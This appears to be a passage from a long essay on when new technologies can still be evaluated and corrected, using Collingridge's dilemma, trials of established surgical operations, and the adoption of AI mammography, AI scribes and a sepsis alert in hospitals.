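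The hardest cases were products already in wide use when scientists discovered a new way they could do harm. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless until chemists showed in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Thirteen years later, governments signed a treaty to limit them. Leaded petrol was also entrenched, but it took far longer to phase out. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

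Nuclear power is the most awkward example for Collingridge, because he used it to show his dilemma at its worst and Parson counts it among the successes. Parson cites a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from the Chernobyl accident, and an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. He attributes nuclear power's record to conditions that favoured control. There are few reactors, competent organisations run nearly all of them, engineers can build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules. He adds that nuclear waste and the spread of weapons material are still unresolved.

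This record weakens the claim that people cannot manage a technology they do not fully understand. It does not address Collingridge's other objections to nuclear power, which were the large units, the long building times and the cost of discovering that the whole programme was a mistake. For these reasons, a power station could be the wrong one to build even if it is safe.

So the objection is correct that the dilemma does not hold for every technology, and Collingridge's longer wording already allowed for exceptions. The dilemma is still a tendency, stronger for some technologies than for others. Parson expects it to be strong where harm depends on how people respond to a technology, as with smartphones, and where one name covers many loosely related activities. He puts artificial intelligence in the second group, along with synthetic biology and nanotechnology. A rule aimed at everything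 called AI may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, and developers may avoid it by changing their methods slightly.

### What changeability costs

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is generally expensive, and Croy turned this into his main objection. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor or correct it. A developer choosing between a flexible design and a cheaper rigid one cannot tell whether flexibility is worth the extra cost, since the mistakes that eventually appear may be trivial. Croy adds that when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, it may be reasonable to accept a less flexible approach that produces results sooner.

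Suppose a health service can offer a new treatment either by building one large specialist centre or by leasing equipment for ten existing hospitals. In this invented example, leasing costs £30 million more over the life of the service. If the treatment turns out to have a serious fault, it does £10 million of damage a year until the service is replaced. Replacing the centre takes eight years and costs £100 million, so the fault costs £180 million in total. Replacing the leased service takes one year and costs £20 million, so the total is £30 million.

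| Chance of a serious fault | Expected extra cost: specialist centre | Expected extra cost: leased service |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £9m | £31.5m |
| 20% | £36m | £36m |
| 40% | £72m | £42m |

The leased service is the better choice only if the chance of a serious fault is above 20%. If faults were a tenth as costly, the leased service would save at most £15 million, which is less than the extra £30 million it costs. Croy is therefore right that flexibility is not worth paying for in itself, and that someone has to estimate how likely and how bad the errors will be.

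That view can be rough, however. The health service only needs to know whether something serious goes wrong more or less often than one time in five, not what the fault will be. Genus and Stirling suggest that this knowledge might come from the record of similar past decisions, which Collingridge wanted people to learn from even when they know little about the technology in front of them. A planner who looked up how many large specialist centres had needed expensive changes would have a usable starting figure. Collingridge distrusted putting probabilities on unknown outcomes, but a rule for choosing flexible options needs at least a rough probability.

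Croy's suggestion is more modest than Collingridge's. He would require only that some of the alternatives under development always be easy to correct. This is much cheaper than making every technology flexible, and it leaves something to fall back on. In surgery, it might mean that some hospitals keep training surgeons in the older open operation after most have changed to keyhole surgery, which would also give researchers a comparison group.

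Genus and Stirling see a further drawback in Collingridge's preference for small steps. Climate change may require fast, large-scale changes to energy systems, and a society that makes only easily reversible decisions may move too slowly. They suggest that many small changes can add up to a transformation, but they accept that the tension between speed and reversibility remains.

### Who has the power to change it

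A technology that is easy to change may stay as it is because nobody is able to make the decision. For example, Claxton and colleagues thought NICE's threat to withdraw a drug was not credible, even though doctors could easily have stopped new prescriptions.

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions govern AI systems, tries to specify what is missing in such cases. People who notice a problem need a way to record the evidence and get it to an authority responsible for the system. The authority needs to give reasons that others can review and have the practical powers to act on its decision. An advisory panel doesn't meet this test if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts. An institution can meet it and still keep a system after assessing it, provided that it documents its reasons and can reconsider later. The test is meant to be checked against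 decision records, so a body that exists formally but has never changed anything would not count as evidence.

The speed of technological change is a separate difficulty. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs Collingridge's dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up. Writers on AI safety describe a similar bind as an "evidence dilemma". Parson would let regulators act earlier and on weaker evidence, provided they can tighten, loosen or redirect their controls as they learn. He would also delegate more of these decisions to expert bodies. He recognises that this gives firms less certainty about how to contest a ruling and moves power away from elected legislatures. His approach also depends on regulators being willing to loosen controls that prove unnecessary, and controls, like technologies, can become entrenched.

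Some AI systems are technically much easier to change than others. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, although its customers may object, but it cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

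## Whether trials of established operations come too late

Buxton's remark implies that once surgeons have taken up a new operation, they will seldom return to the old one and won't agree to test the new one. Researchers have sometimes attempted trials long after an operation became routine, so there is evidence on whether he was right.

### How the chance of a trial closes

Stocking wanted researchers to assess a technique before the opinion leaders in its field commit to a view, because most clinicians then follow their lead. Mowatt and colleagues report that Stocking feared a thorough study would take too long and called for "quick and dirty" ones. They liked the idea but wondered whether a rough study was reliable enough to base later decisions on. An encouraging result could also hinder a later trial by convincing the people whose doubts make one possible.

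After respected surgeons adopt an operation, newspapers report the small scars and short hospital stays but say little about rare injuries, because nobody has counted them yet. Patients start asking for the operation, and a surgeon who proposes a trial has to tell them that they may get the old one instead. The health economist Mark Sculpher observed that it was hard to persuade patients to accept that chance. Mowatt and colleagues suspected that such patients had not heard enough about the uncertainties.

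Surgeons lose their equipoise, or uncertainty about which operation is better, as they practise a new one. The Dundee surgeon Alfred Cuschieri pointed out in 1995 that by the time they are good at it, they often prefer it. They have also seen their own patients go home early. A surgeon notices quick recoveries within weeks but might see a rare injury only once in several years.

### How fast an operation can spread

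The usual model of how an operation spreads is an S-shaped logistic curve. The share of surgeons using it, p, grows at r × p × (1 − p) per year, where r is the growth rate. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few surgeons are left to convert. Going from 10% to 90% takes 2 × ln 9 ÷ r years, which is about 4.4 years if r is 1 and 2.2 years if r is 2.

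Suppose the organisers start work when 10% of surgeons use the operation, then spend three years setting up the trial and three more recruiting patients.

| Growth rate per year | Years from 10% to 90% | Share using it when recruitment opens | Share using it when recruitment ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 33% | 69% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 69% | 98% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 98% | nearly 100% |

When growth is slow, surgeons remain divided throughout recruitment, which suits a trial. At a growth rate of 1, nearly a third of surgeons still do the old operation when recruitment opens, but only one in fifty does when it ends. At a growth rate of 2, the trial has hardly any comparison group from the start.

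Keyhole gallbladder removal spread at close to the fastest of these rates. In Pennsylvania, surgeons used it for 6.1% of gallbladder removals in 1990 and 71.6% in 1992, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Health Care Technology and Its Assessment in Eight Countries* (1995), a report for the US Congress. That implies a growth rate of about 1.8 a year. In Scotland the share rose from 2% in 1990 to 50% in 1992, nearly the same rate. But the Scottish share levelled off at about 64% from 1993, so even a popular operation may not completely replace the old one.

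The model assumes that nobody limits an operation's use. American colon surgeons deliberately kept the share of keyhole operations down during a trial. In England and Wales, keyhole surgery for cancer of the gullet stayed at about half of operations even though nobody imposed a limit. Mowatt and colleagues estimated, from publication counts for gallbladder removal and the prenatal test, that the opportunity to start a trial lasted two or three years after the first clinical paper. Two techniques are too few to establish a general rule, but the estimate is about what one would expect from the faster curves.

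### Keyhole gallbladder removal

Surgeons have treated painful gallstones by removing the gallbladder since 1882, usually through a cut 10 to 15 cm long. *The Need for Registries in the Early Scientific Evaluation of Surgical Innovations* (Köckerling, 2014) dates the first keyhole removal to 1985, by Erich Mühe in Germany, and the first using a video camera to 1987, by Philippe Mouret in France. American surgeons saw the keyhole operation at a professional meeting in late 1989, in a video made by the equipment's main manufacturer. Within 18 months, about half of practising US general surgeons, some 15,000 people, had learned to do it.

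Surgeons faced few barriers to adopting the new way of removing the gallbladder. The US Food and Drug Administration asked for no clinical data, because similar instruments were already in use. Medicare's advisers declined to do a full assessment, reasoning that gallbladder removal was already known to work and this was only a different way of doing it. Many early adopters trained at manufacturers' workshops, some of which offered two days or less of instruction and practice on pigs. In a national survey, surgeons said they had adopted the operation to keep up to date, to meet patients' preferences, and to avoid losing referrals.

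#### The trial that never took place

Cuschieri, who led the first such operation in Britain in 1989, called for randomised trials that same year. A large group of German hospitals considered running one but postponed it while their surgeons learned to operate safely, which was the standard reason for waiting. By the time they had operated on their first 100 patients, people were arguing that the benefits were too obvious for randomisation to be ethical. The group reported in 1991 that it had missed the opportunity for a trial.

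Yet others were still starting trials that year. Trondsen and colleagues had begun randomising as soon as the operation reached their hospital in 1990. In Canada, Barkun and colleagues still managed to run a trial after letting surgeons do at least 30 keyhole removals each. In 1992 researchers sent 40 research ethics committees an imaginary protocol for a trial of keyhole against open surgery. Twenty-five approved it, 12 declined to comment and only three thought it unethical. Surgeons in the same survey broadly supported a trial, but those with more keyhole experience were less convinced it was needed. The ethical obstacle in Germany was therefore probably the opinion of the surgeons involved, which most of the committees surveyed elsewhere did not share.

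Recruitment was difficult, although it did not get steadily harder. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that European trials filled slowly because neither patients nor doctors wanted to forgo the new technique. McGinn and colleagues, who compared keyhole removal with a small open cut between 1991 and 1995, had trouble in the first year or two persuading patients to join if a doctor had referred them specifically for keyhole surgery. Newspaper reports of patients injured by surgeons then partly reopened the question of which operation was better, and patients began to be reluctant to have keyhole surgery instead.

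#### What the small trials could not show

In 1996, Downs and colleagues found ten trials comparing keyhole with open gallbladder removal. The trials had 553 patients in total, and the largest had 101. That was enough to show that patients went home sooner and had less pain after keyhole surgery. But the main danger of keyhole surgery is cutting the bile duct, which carries bile to the gut, and this is rare. If, for example, open surgery injured the duct in 0.2% of patients and keyhole surgery in 0.6%, a trial would need about 3,900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

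A 2006 review described by Köckerling eventually combined all the evidence, which came from 38 trials with 2,338 patients, an average of 62 each. The reviewers found no difference in deaths, complications or operating time, but patients had shorter stays and recovered faster after keyhole surgery. They concluded that the results confirmed what surgeons already preferred. If the injury rates were as in the illustration, there would have been about two injuries in one group and seven in the other across all 38 trials, so finding no difference in complications is weak reassurance about injuries.

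The late trials raised a doubt, which enthusiasts had missed, about how much keyhole surgery itself speeds recovery. Some surgeons were removing gallbladders through an open cut of only 5 to 7 cm. From 1992 to 1995, Majeed and colleagues randomised 193 patients to this operation or keyhole surgery. They put identical dressings on everyone, so that at first neither patients nor carers knew which operation each patient had had, and let patients decide when to go home. Keyhole surgery took longer and gave no significant advantage in hospital stay or recovery. Some of the fast recovery in other studies may therefore have come from what patients and staff expected. Mowatt and colleagues suggest instead that seeing a tiny scar may itself help a patient recover, in which case hiding it removes a real benefit. By the time the result came out, most surgeons had already switched to keyhole surgery,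 and they did not switch back.

After the easier operation was introduced, the number of gallbladder removals also rose by about 30% in several American states, probably because people with milder symptoms now accepted surgery. One American health plan found that its total spending on gallbladder removal rose by 11.4% between 1988 and 1992, although each operation cost 25.1% less on average. A trial that randomised patients between two ways of removing the gallbladder would not have detected these increases, because everyone in it was already having the operation.

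Cuschieri changed his mind about the need for trials. In 1995 he argued that an audit of results was enough for gallbladder removal, since surgeons were doing the same thing inside the body as before. He called the operation's spread "the biggest unaudited free-for-all in the history of surgery". New York's health department identified 192 complicated keyhole removals between August 1990 and June 1992, and found that several of the major injuries involved surgeons with little experience. A large trial that opened in 1990 might well have ended in the same preference for keyhole surgery, but it could have measured such injuries and given hospitals a reason to demand proper training.

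### How often trials run out of patients

If trials of surgery usually came too late, many of them should fail to recruit. *Discontinuation and non-publication of surgical randomised controlled trials* (Chapman, Shelton and colleagues, 2014) followed up 395 trials registered in 2008 and 2009. Investigators stopped 81 early, citing poor recruitment for 36, or 9% of the total. *Completion and Publication Rates of Randomized Controlled Trials in Surgery* (Rosenthal, Kasenda and colleagues, 2015) used ethics committees' files on trials approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. Investigators abandoned 43% of the 127 surgical trials and 27% of the 736 medical ones. Slow recruitment ended 18% of the surgical trials and 11% of the medical ones.

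These high rates are a poor measure of how often a trial comes too late, because recruitment also fails when the disease is rarer than the organisers thought or when busy doctors forget to ask patients. Cook notes that large late trials depend on both surgeons and patients remaining uncertain, and neither review recorded whether they were. On the other hand, the reviews leave out trials that nobody proposed because everyone thought it was too late. The German gallbladder trial would not appear in either count if its organisers never registered it or sought approval.

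### Late trials that overturned established practice

*A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested a medical practice already in use. In 146 of these (40%), the practice was no better than an older or simpler alternative, or was worse. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

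Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) extended the search in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*. They went through more than 3,000 randomised trials in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *The Lancet* and the later issues of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Before counting an apparent reversal, they looked for systematic reviews that disagreed with it. About a third of the 396 reversals concerned drugs and about a fifth procedures.

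Neither sample supports the popular claim that 40% of established medicine is wrong, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and leading journals favor surprising results. For Buxton's law the samples have a further bias, because they contain only trials that somebody managed to run. They include hundreds of established practices that could still be tested, but they don't show how many could not be. Most of the reversed practices were also not operations, and it is easier to stop giving a drug than to revive a surgical skill.

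#### Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer

The Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer (LACC) trial, which opened in 2008, tested an operation that surgeons had been doing since the early 1990s. Women with early cervical cancer often have the uterus and surrounding tissue removed, and surgeons had moved from open to keyhole surgery for this operation. The trial's organisers designed it to show that keyhole surgery was no worse than open surgery, and admitted only hospitals that had sent in results from at least ten keyhole cases and two unedited videos.

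Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues (2018) reported the result in *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer*. They had randomised 631 of a planned 740 women at 33 hospitals when the safety committee intervened because more women were dying after keyhole surgery. After four and a half years, 86.0% of the keyhole group were alive without cancer, compared with 96.5% of the open group. In the first report, the estimated risk of death was six times as high after keyhole surgery, based on only 22 deaths. In the final analysis, published in 2024, it was 2.7 times as high, with 90.6% of the keyhole group and 96.2% of the open group alive at four and a half years.

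It took nine years to recruit those women, or about two a year at each hospital, and keyhole surgery was spreading in the meantime. *Survival after Minimally Invasive Radical Hysterectomy for Early-Stage Cervical Cancer* (Melamed, Margul and colleagues, 2018) examined the records of 2,461 American women who had the operation between 2010 and 2013, half of them by keyhole surgery. After adjustment for differences between the groups, 9.1% of the keyhole patients had died within four years, compared with 5.3% of the others. If keyhole surgery caused the whole difference, it accounts for about 47 deaths among the 1,225 women who had it. The study was not randomised, but its result agrees with that of a randomised trial.

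After the trial, American guidelines made open surgery the standard. An analysis of US hospital records published in 2021 found that keyhole surgery for this cancer fell by about three quarters at academic hospitals but by only about a fifth at other hospitals. Some surgeons argued that particular instruments or poor technique had spread the cancer cells, and that a careful keyhole operation might still be safe. Groups in Sweden and the United States have since started new randomised trials comparing robot-assisted surgery with open surgery. The late trial therefore restored enough uncertainty among surgeons for new trials to begin, some 25 years after keyhole surgery for this cancer was introduced.

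#### Keyhole surgery for worn knees

In knee arthroscopy, a surgeon looks inside the joint with a camera and can wash it out or trim rough tissue. By 2002 American surgeons were doing this more than 650,000 times a year for arthritis or knee pain. That year Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues published *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee*, in which they randomised 180 patients to trimming, washing out or a sham operation in which the surgeon only cut the skin. Over two years, neither trimming nor washing out gave more relief than the sham.

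Although the procedure was common and the trial gave patients a one in three chance of getting nothing, 180 of the 324 who were eligible agreed to join. They were mostly men treated by one surgeon at a single veterans' hospital, so other patients may be harder to persuade. A Canadian trial in 2008 also found no benefit from adding surgery to physiotherapy and drugs.

Practice changed much more slowly. Medicare restricted payment in 2004. Howard, Brophy and Howell (2012) found that by 2008, six years after the trial, the number of these operations for arthritis in Florida had fallen by 47% from its 2001 level. Over a similar period the total number of knee arthroscopies in the United States rose, because surgeons were doing more of them for torn cartilage. Many middle-aged people have both a tear and some arthritis, so part of the fall may have come from surgeons recording the tear as the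 reason for operating. In 2013 a Finnish trial of 146 patients found that trimming a worn, torn cartilage was also no better than a sham operation. In 2017 an international panel that advised strongly against nearly all such surgery estimated that surgeons were still doing it more than two million times a year worldwide.

The contrast with cervical cancer is not surprising, because a patient whose cancer returns is visible evidence against the surgeon's choice, while most patients with sore knees feel better for a while whatever the surgeon does. The knee operation was also profitable, and harmless enough for surgeons to keep doing it in good conscience.

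### The emphysema trial that Medicare required

A payer can sometimes make a trial possible again after an operation has spread. Emphysema destroys the walls of the air sacs, so the lungs over-inflate and the patient struggles to move air in and out. In 1993 surgeons began removing the worst-affected parts, about a quarter to a third of each lung, to give the remaining tissue room to work. Medicare claims for the operation rose from a few hundred a year in the early 1990s to more than 2,000 in 1995, according to Duke Health, a North Carolina hospital group. Medicare officials then examined 711 consecutive claims. Within a year, 26% of the patients had died, 40% had gone back into hospital and 16% had needed long-term care. These results were much worse than surgeons had reported in journals.

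Medicare stopped paying for lung volume reduction surgery around the start of 1996, and many other insurers followed, as NewYork-Presbyterian's *Patients With Severe Emphysema Benefit From Surgery, Government Study Shows* reports. From 1997 to 2003, Medicare paid only for patients in a trial, according to *Lung Volume Reduction Surgery* (2005), a notice from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. It introduced this restriction after the operation had spread. Surgeons in the trial also had to agree not to do the operation on anyone outside it.

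#### What the trial found

Recruitment ran from January 1998 to July 2002. *Long-acting beta-agonists reduce mortality of patients with severe and very severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, which reuses the trial's data, reports that doctors at 17 hospitals assessed 3,777 patients and found 1,218 they could randomise. All of these patients did a course of exercise and rehabilitation, then half had surgery and half had medical treatment.

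In 2001 the researchers announced that patients with very poor lung function and other risk factors, such as damage spread evenly through the lungs, should not have the operation. Of the 70 such patients who had surgery, 16 per cent died soon afterwards, compared with none of the similar patients on medical treatment, according to *Management of Refractory Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*. The trial excluded such patients from then on.

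Among all 1,218 patients, 7.9% of the surgical group and 1.3% of the medical group died within 90 days. But by the end of follow-up, 26% of each group had died, according to NEJM Journal Watch (2003). Patients who survived surgery were more likely to have improved their exercise capacity. *Update on Pharmaceutical and Minimally Invasive Management Strategies for Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* gives the share who improved by a useful amount.

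| Time after entering the trial | Surgery | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28% | 4% |
| 12 months | 22% | 5% |
| 24 months | 15% | 3% |

Patients with damage mainly in the upper lungs and low exercise capacity also lived longer after surgery. No uncontrolled series could have established all this. The Medicare claims showed a 26% death rate but had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much of it was due to surgery and how much to emphysema.

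#### The case against the trial

One of the surgeons who introduced the operation criticises the trial in a panel discussion, *Inside the operating room*. He accepts that researchers should have randomised patients when keyhole surgery first appeared, because open surgery was an alternative. But these emphysema patients had no other effective treatment, and he believed that hundreds of them had already benefited tremendously. He thinks a careful case series is enough in such situations. The trial cost $50 million and took eight years, during which the number of operations fell and the typical centre did fewer than six a year, too few for surgeons to improve a new technique.

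He also blames the organisers for the deaths among high-risk patients. When recruitment went slowly, they relaxed the entry rules on lung function two years into the trial, and he says most of the excess deaths were among people whom the original rules would have excluded. He argues that the publicity ruined the operation's reputation, so the trial's proof that it had value for some patients came "a bit too late".

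He had a stake in the operation, but his complaint about delay has force. From 1996 to 2004, people with the right pattern of emphysema had to wait for Medicare to pay for the operation unless they entered the trial and were randomly assigned to surgery. His complaint about the entry rules is a weaker argument against trials, because outside a trial no rule stopped surgeons from operating on such patients, and the Medicare claims suggest that some surgeons had been choosing patients badly. *Expanding Lung Volume Reduction Surgery Indications* says that even after the trial, many centres kept operating on carefully selected people whom its results would have ruled out.

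### Too late for what

These cases separate three meanings of "too late" that Buxton's sentence runs together.

| Operation | Could researchers still randomise? | Did practice follow the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Keyhole gallbladder removal | Yes, but only in small trials | No change when a small open cut did as well |
| Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer | Yes, slowly, over nine years | Large fall at academic hospitals, small fall elsewhere |
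| Arthroscopy for worn knees | Yes, even against a sham | About half as many for arthritis in Florida after six years |
| Lung surgery for emphysema | Yes, once Medicare stopped paying outside the trial | Payment only for selected patients |

Even after an operation is established, some patients and surgeons will usually still agree to a randomised trial. A trial becomes impractical when the operation spreads quickly, patients can have it on request and nobody with authority wants to restrict it. The American prenatal-test centres were in that position, but Medicare was not, because it could refuse to pay. Trials for rare injuries become impractical sooner, because researchers need thousands of willing patients and may find only a hundred.

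Practice can change after a late trial, but unevenly. It changed fastest for cervical cancer, where keyhole surgery led to more deaths than the older open operation, which surgeons could still do. The change might have been slower if another ten years of trainees had learned only keyhole surgery. Doctors have also ignored early trials, as they did with stilbestrol, so part of the slow response to late trials has little to do with their timing.

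Buxton's argument is strongest when an operation is harmful. Suppose 1,000 patients a year are suitable for an operation that is spreading at a growth rate of 1, and researchers publish a trial six years after its share reaches 10%. By then about 3,800 people have had the operation, or about 4,900 at a growth rate of 2. If it causes five or six extra deaths per hundred patients, as keyhole surgery for cervical cancer appears to, roughly 200 to 300 people have died of it before anyone can be sure it is harmful.

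But the same arithmetic weakens the usual excuse for doing nothing. When 10% of suitable patients have such an operation, each further year of ignorance leads to five or six extra deaths per 1,000 suitable patients. When all of them have it, each year leads to 50 or 60, so ignorance does the most harm at the stage when people say it is too late to find out.

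## Evidence on AI tools in hospitals

Hospitals have adopted some AI tools after a randomised trial and others well before one. Swedish researchers tested AI reading of mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, in a large trial before it became standard practice. American hospitals took up AI note-taking before anyone had published a trial of it. Hundreds of them were also already using a computer alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when an outside team published a test of its accuracy in 2021.

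| Tool | How far it had spread | First randomised results |
|---|---|---|
| AI reading of mammograms | Limited routine use when the Swedish trial opened in 2021 | 2023, from 80,033 women |
| AI note-taking | Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals on the largest records system by June 2025 | Late 2025, from 238 physicians in one trial and 66 clinicians in another |
| Sepsis alert | Released in 2018, in hundreds of hospitals by 2021 | 2021, from about 600 patients in one emergency department |

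### The Swedish mammography trial

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomised 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial product that scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

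The first results covered 80,033 women. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 6.1 cancers were found per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could just about have been due to chance, so the researchers claimed only that AI had not reduced detection. When all the women were counted, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and radiologists did 44% less reading with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

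Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers aimed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met that aim but did not show that AI prevented any.

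Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, while the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. In the AI group, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and missed 1.55, so it caught 6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5%.

Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but doctors diagnosed about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Either some women screened without AI still have undetected cancers, or the AI group includes women whose cancers would never have caused problems. The expert panel favours the first explanation, because most of the extra tumours were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening rounds should help to settle the question, because if AI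 only found the cancers sooner, there will be fewer left to find in that group.

The trial avoided most of the recruitment trouble that surgeons had in trials of keyhole operations. A woman has the same X-ray whichever way radiologists read it, and her recovery doesn't depend on the method, so she has little reason to insist on one. The hospital also controlled the software, and radiologists could still read in pairs as they always had.

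But the randomised evidence is still one trial of one product in one country. In early 2026 AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported. Some German screening units had meanwhile put AI into routine use, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studied that use without randomisation. The expert panel cites two non-randomised studies in which detection also rose, by 17% and 18%, compared with 29% in MASAI.

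### Note-taking tools

An AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts a note, which the clinician checks. In March 2025 the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) predicted that scribes would be among the fastest-spreading technologies ever in healthcare. The best count comes from *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), which covers the 2,784 American hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest medical records system. By June 2025, 1,744 (62.6%) had adopted a scribe. This figure probably overstates how many clinicians had one, because the researchers counted every hospital in a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing one, even if only some of the health system's clinics had the tool.

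No randomised trial had appeared by then. In the first to be completed, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025) randomised 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual methods for two months from November 2024. Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group, and did not change significantly with DAX.

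UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that time per note fell by 41 seconds for physicians with Nabla and by 18 seconds for those without a scribe. The difference is 23 seconds, so a physician who writes 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes. However, the average includes visits in which the tool wasn't used, and physicians with Nabla used it in only 29.5% of visits. Burnout and workload scores improved with both scribes tested, but the physicians knew which group they were in, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the improvement. Physicians also reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors, most often omissions or wrong pronouns.

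Researchers at the University of Wisconsin's health system randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using an AI scribe at week 1, week 7 or week 13 of a 24-week trial. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, everyone eventually gets the tool, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Guaranteed access makes clinicians easier to recruit, but the comparison group shrank from 44 people to 22 at week 7 and to none at week 13.

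Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and that clinicians spent about 22 minutes less a day on notes. Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, barely rose. Work outside normal hours fell by half an hour a day, but the drop was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

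A larger study without randomisation compared more than 1,800 scribe users at five academic centres with 6,770 colleagues. It also found no significant difference in the time the two groups spent on records outside working hours, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Users had slightly more patient visits, 0.49 extra a week according to the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), and each brought in $167 more a month. Scribes therefore seem to save clinicians some time and probably make them feel better about their work. None of these studies was designed to show whether patients do better or worse.

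The trials came early enough to help the hospitals that ran them, but too late to influence whether American hospitals should buy scribes at all. According to Syfrah's copy of the UCLA trial registration, the study was meant to help the hospital choose a tool before a system-wide roll-out planned for spring 2025. By the time the paper appeared in November, most Epic hospitals had already decided whether to buy scribes.

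### The sepsis alert and its revision

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. The model calculated a risk score from each patient's records, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score was high. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 7% involved sepsis. According to an editorial by Habib (2021), the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity).

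In 1,000 stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis. The alert would catch 23 of them and miss 47. It would also go off for 158 of the other 930, so staff would respond to 181 alerts to find 23 cases. Epic disputed the result. One of the researchers replied, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he thought too imprecise to help patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the researchers blamed the alert's spread on loose federal rules and on how easily hospitals could add it to their records.

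A poor predictor may still be useful if staff respond well to it. In a 2019 trial published in 2021, Tarabichi and colleagues randomised about 600 patients in a Cleveland emergency department. When the Epic alert went to doctors and a pharmacist, patients typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. The trial covered only one department, and much of the improvement may have come from involving the pharmacist.

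Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built with a different statistical method and adjusted to each hospital's past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. The first outside test at several centres came out six months later. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It measured how often each version gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The results were 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

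So the revision is an improvement, although Epic's customers had again installed it before anyone outside the company had checked it at several centres. It still gives many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold score needed to catch 60% was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

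### When the software changes during a trial

A hospital may not know when its software has changed, whereas surgeons know when they have changed an operation. In their slides on the Wisconsin trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) point out that the vendor controls the scribe and gives no notice of updates, so the tool in week 15 may not be the one clinicians used in week 2. A tracker trial can follow successive versions, but its organisers have to know when each begins.

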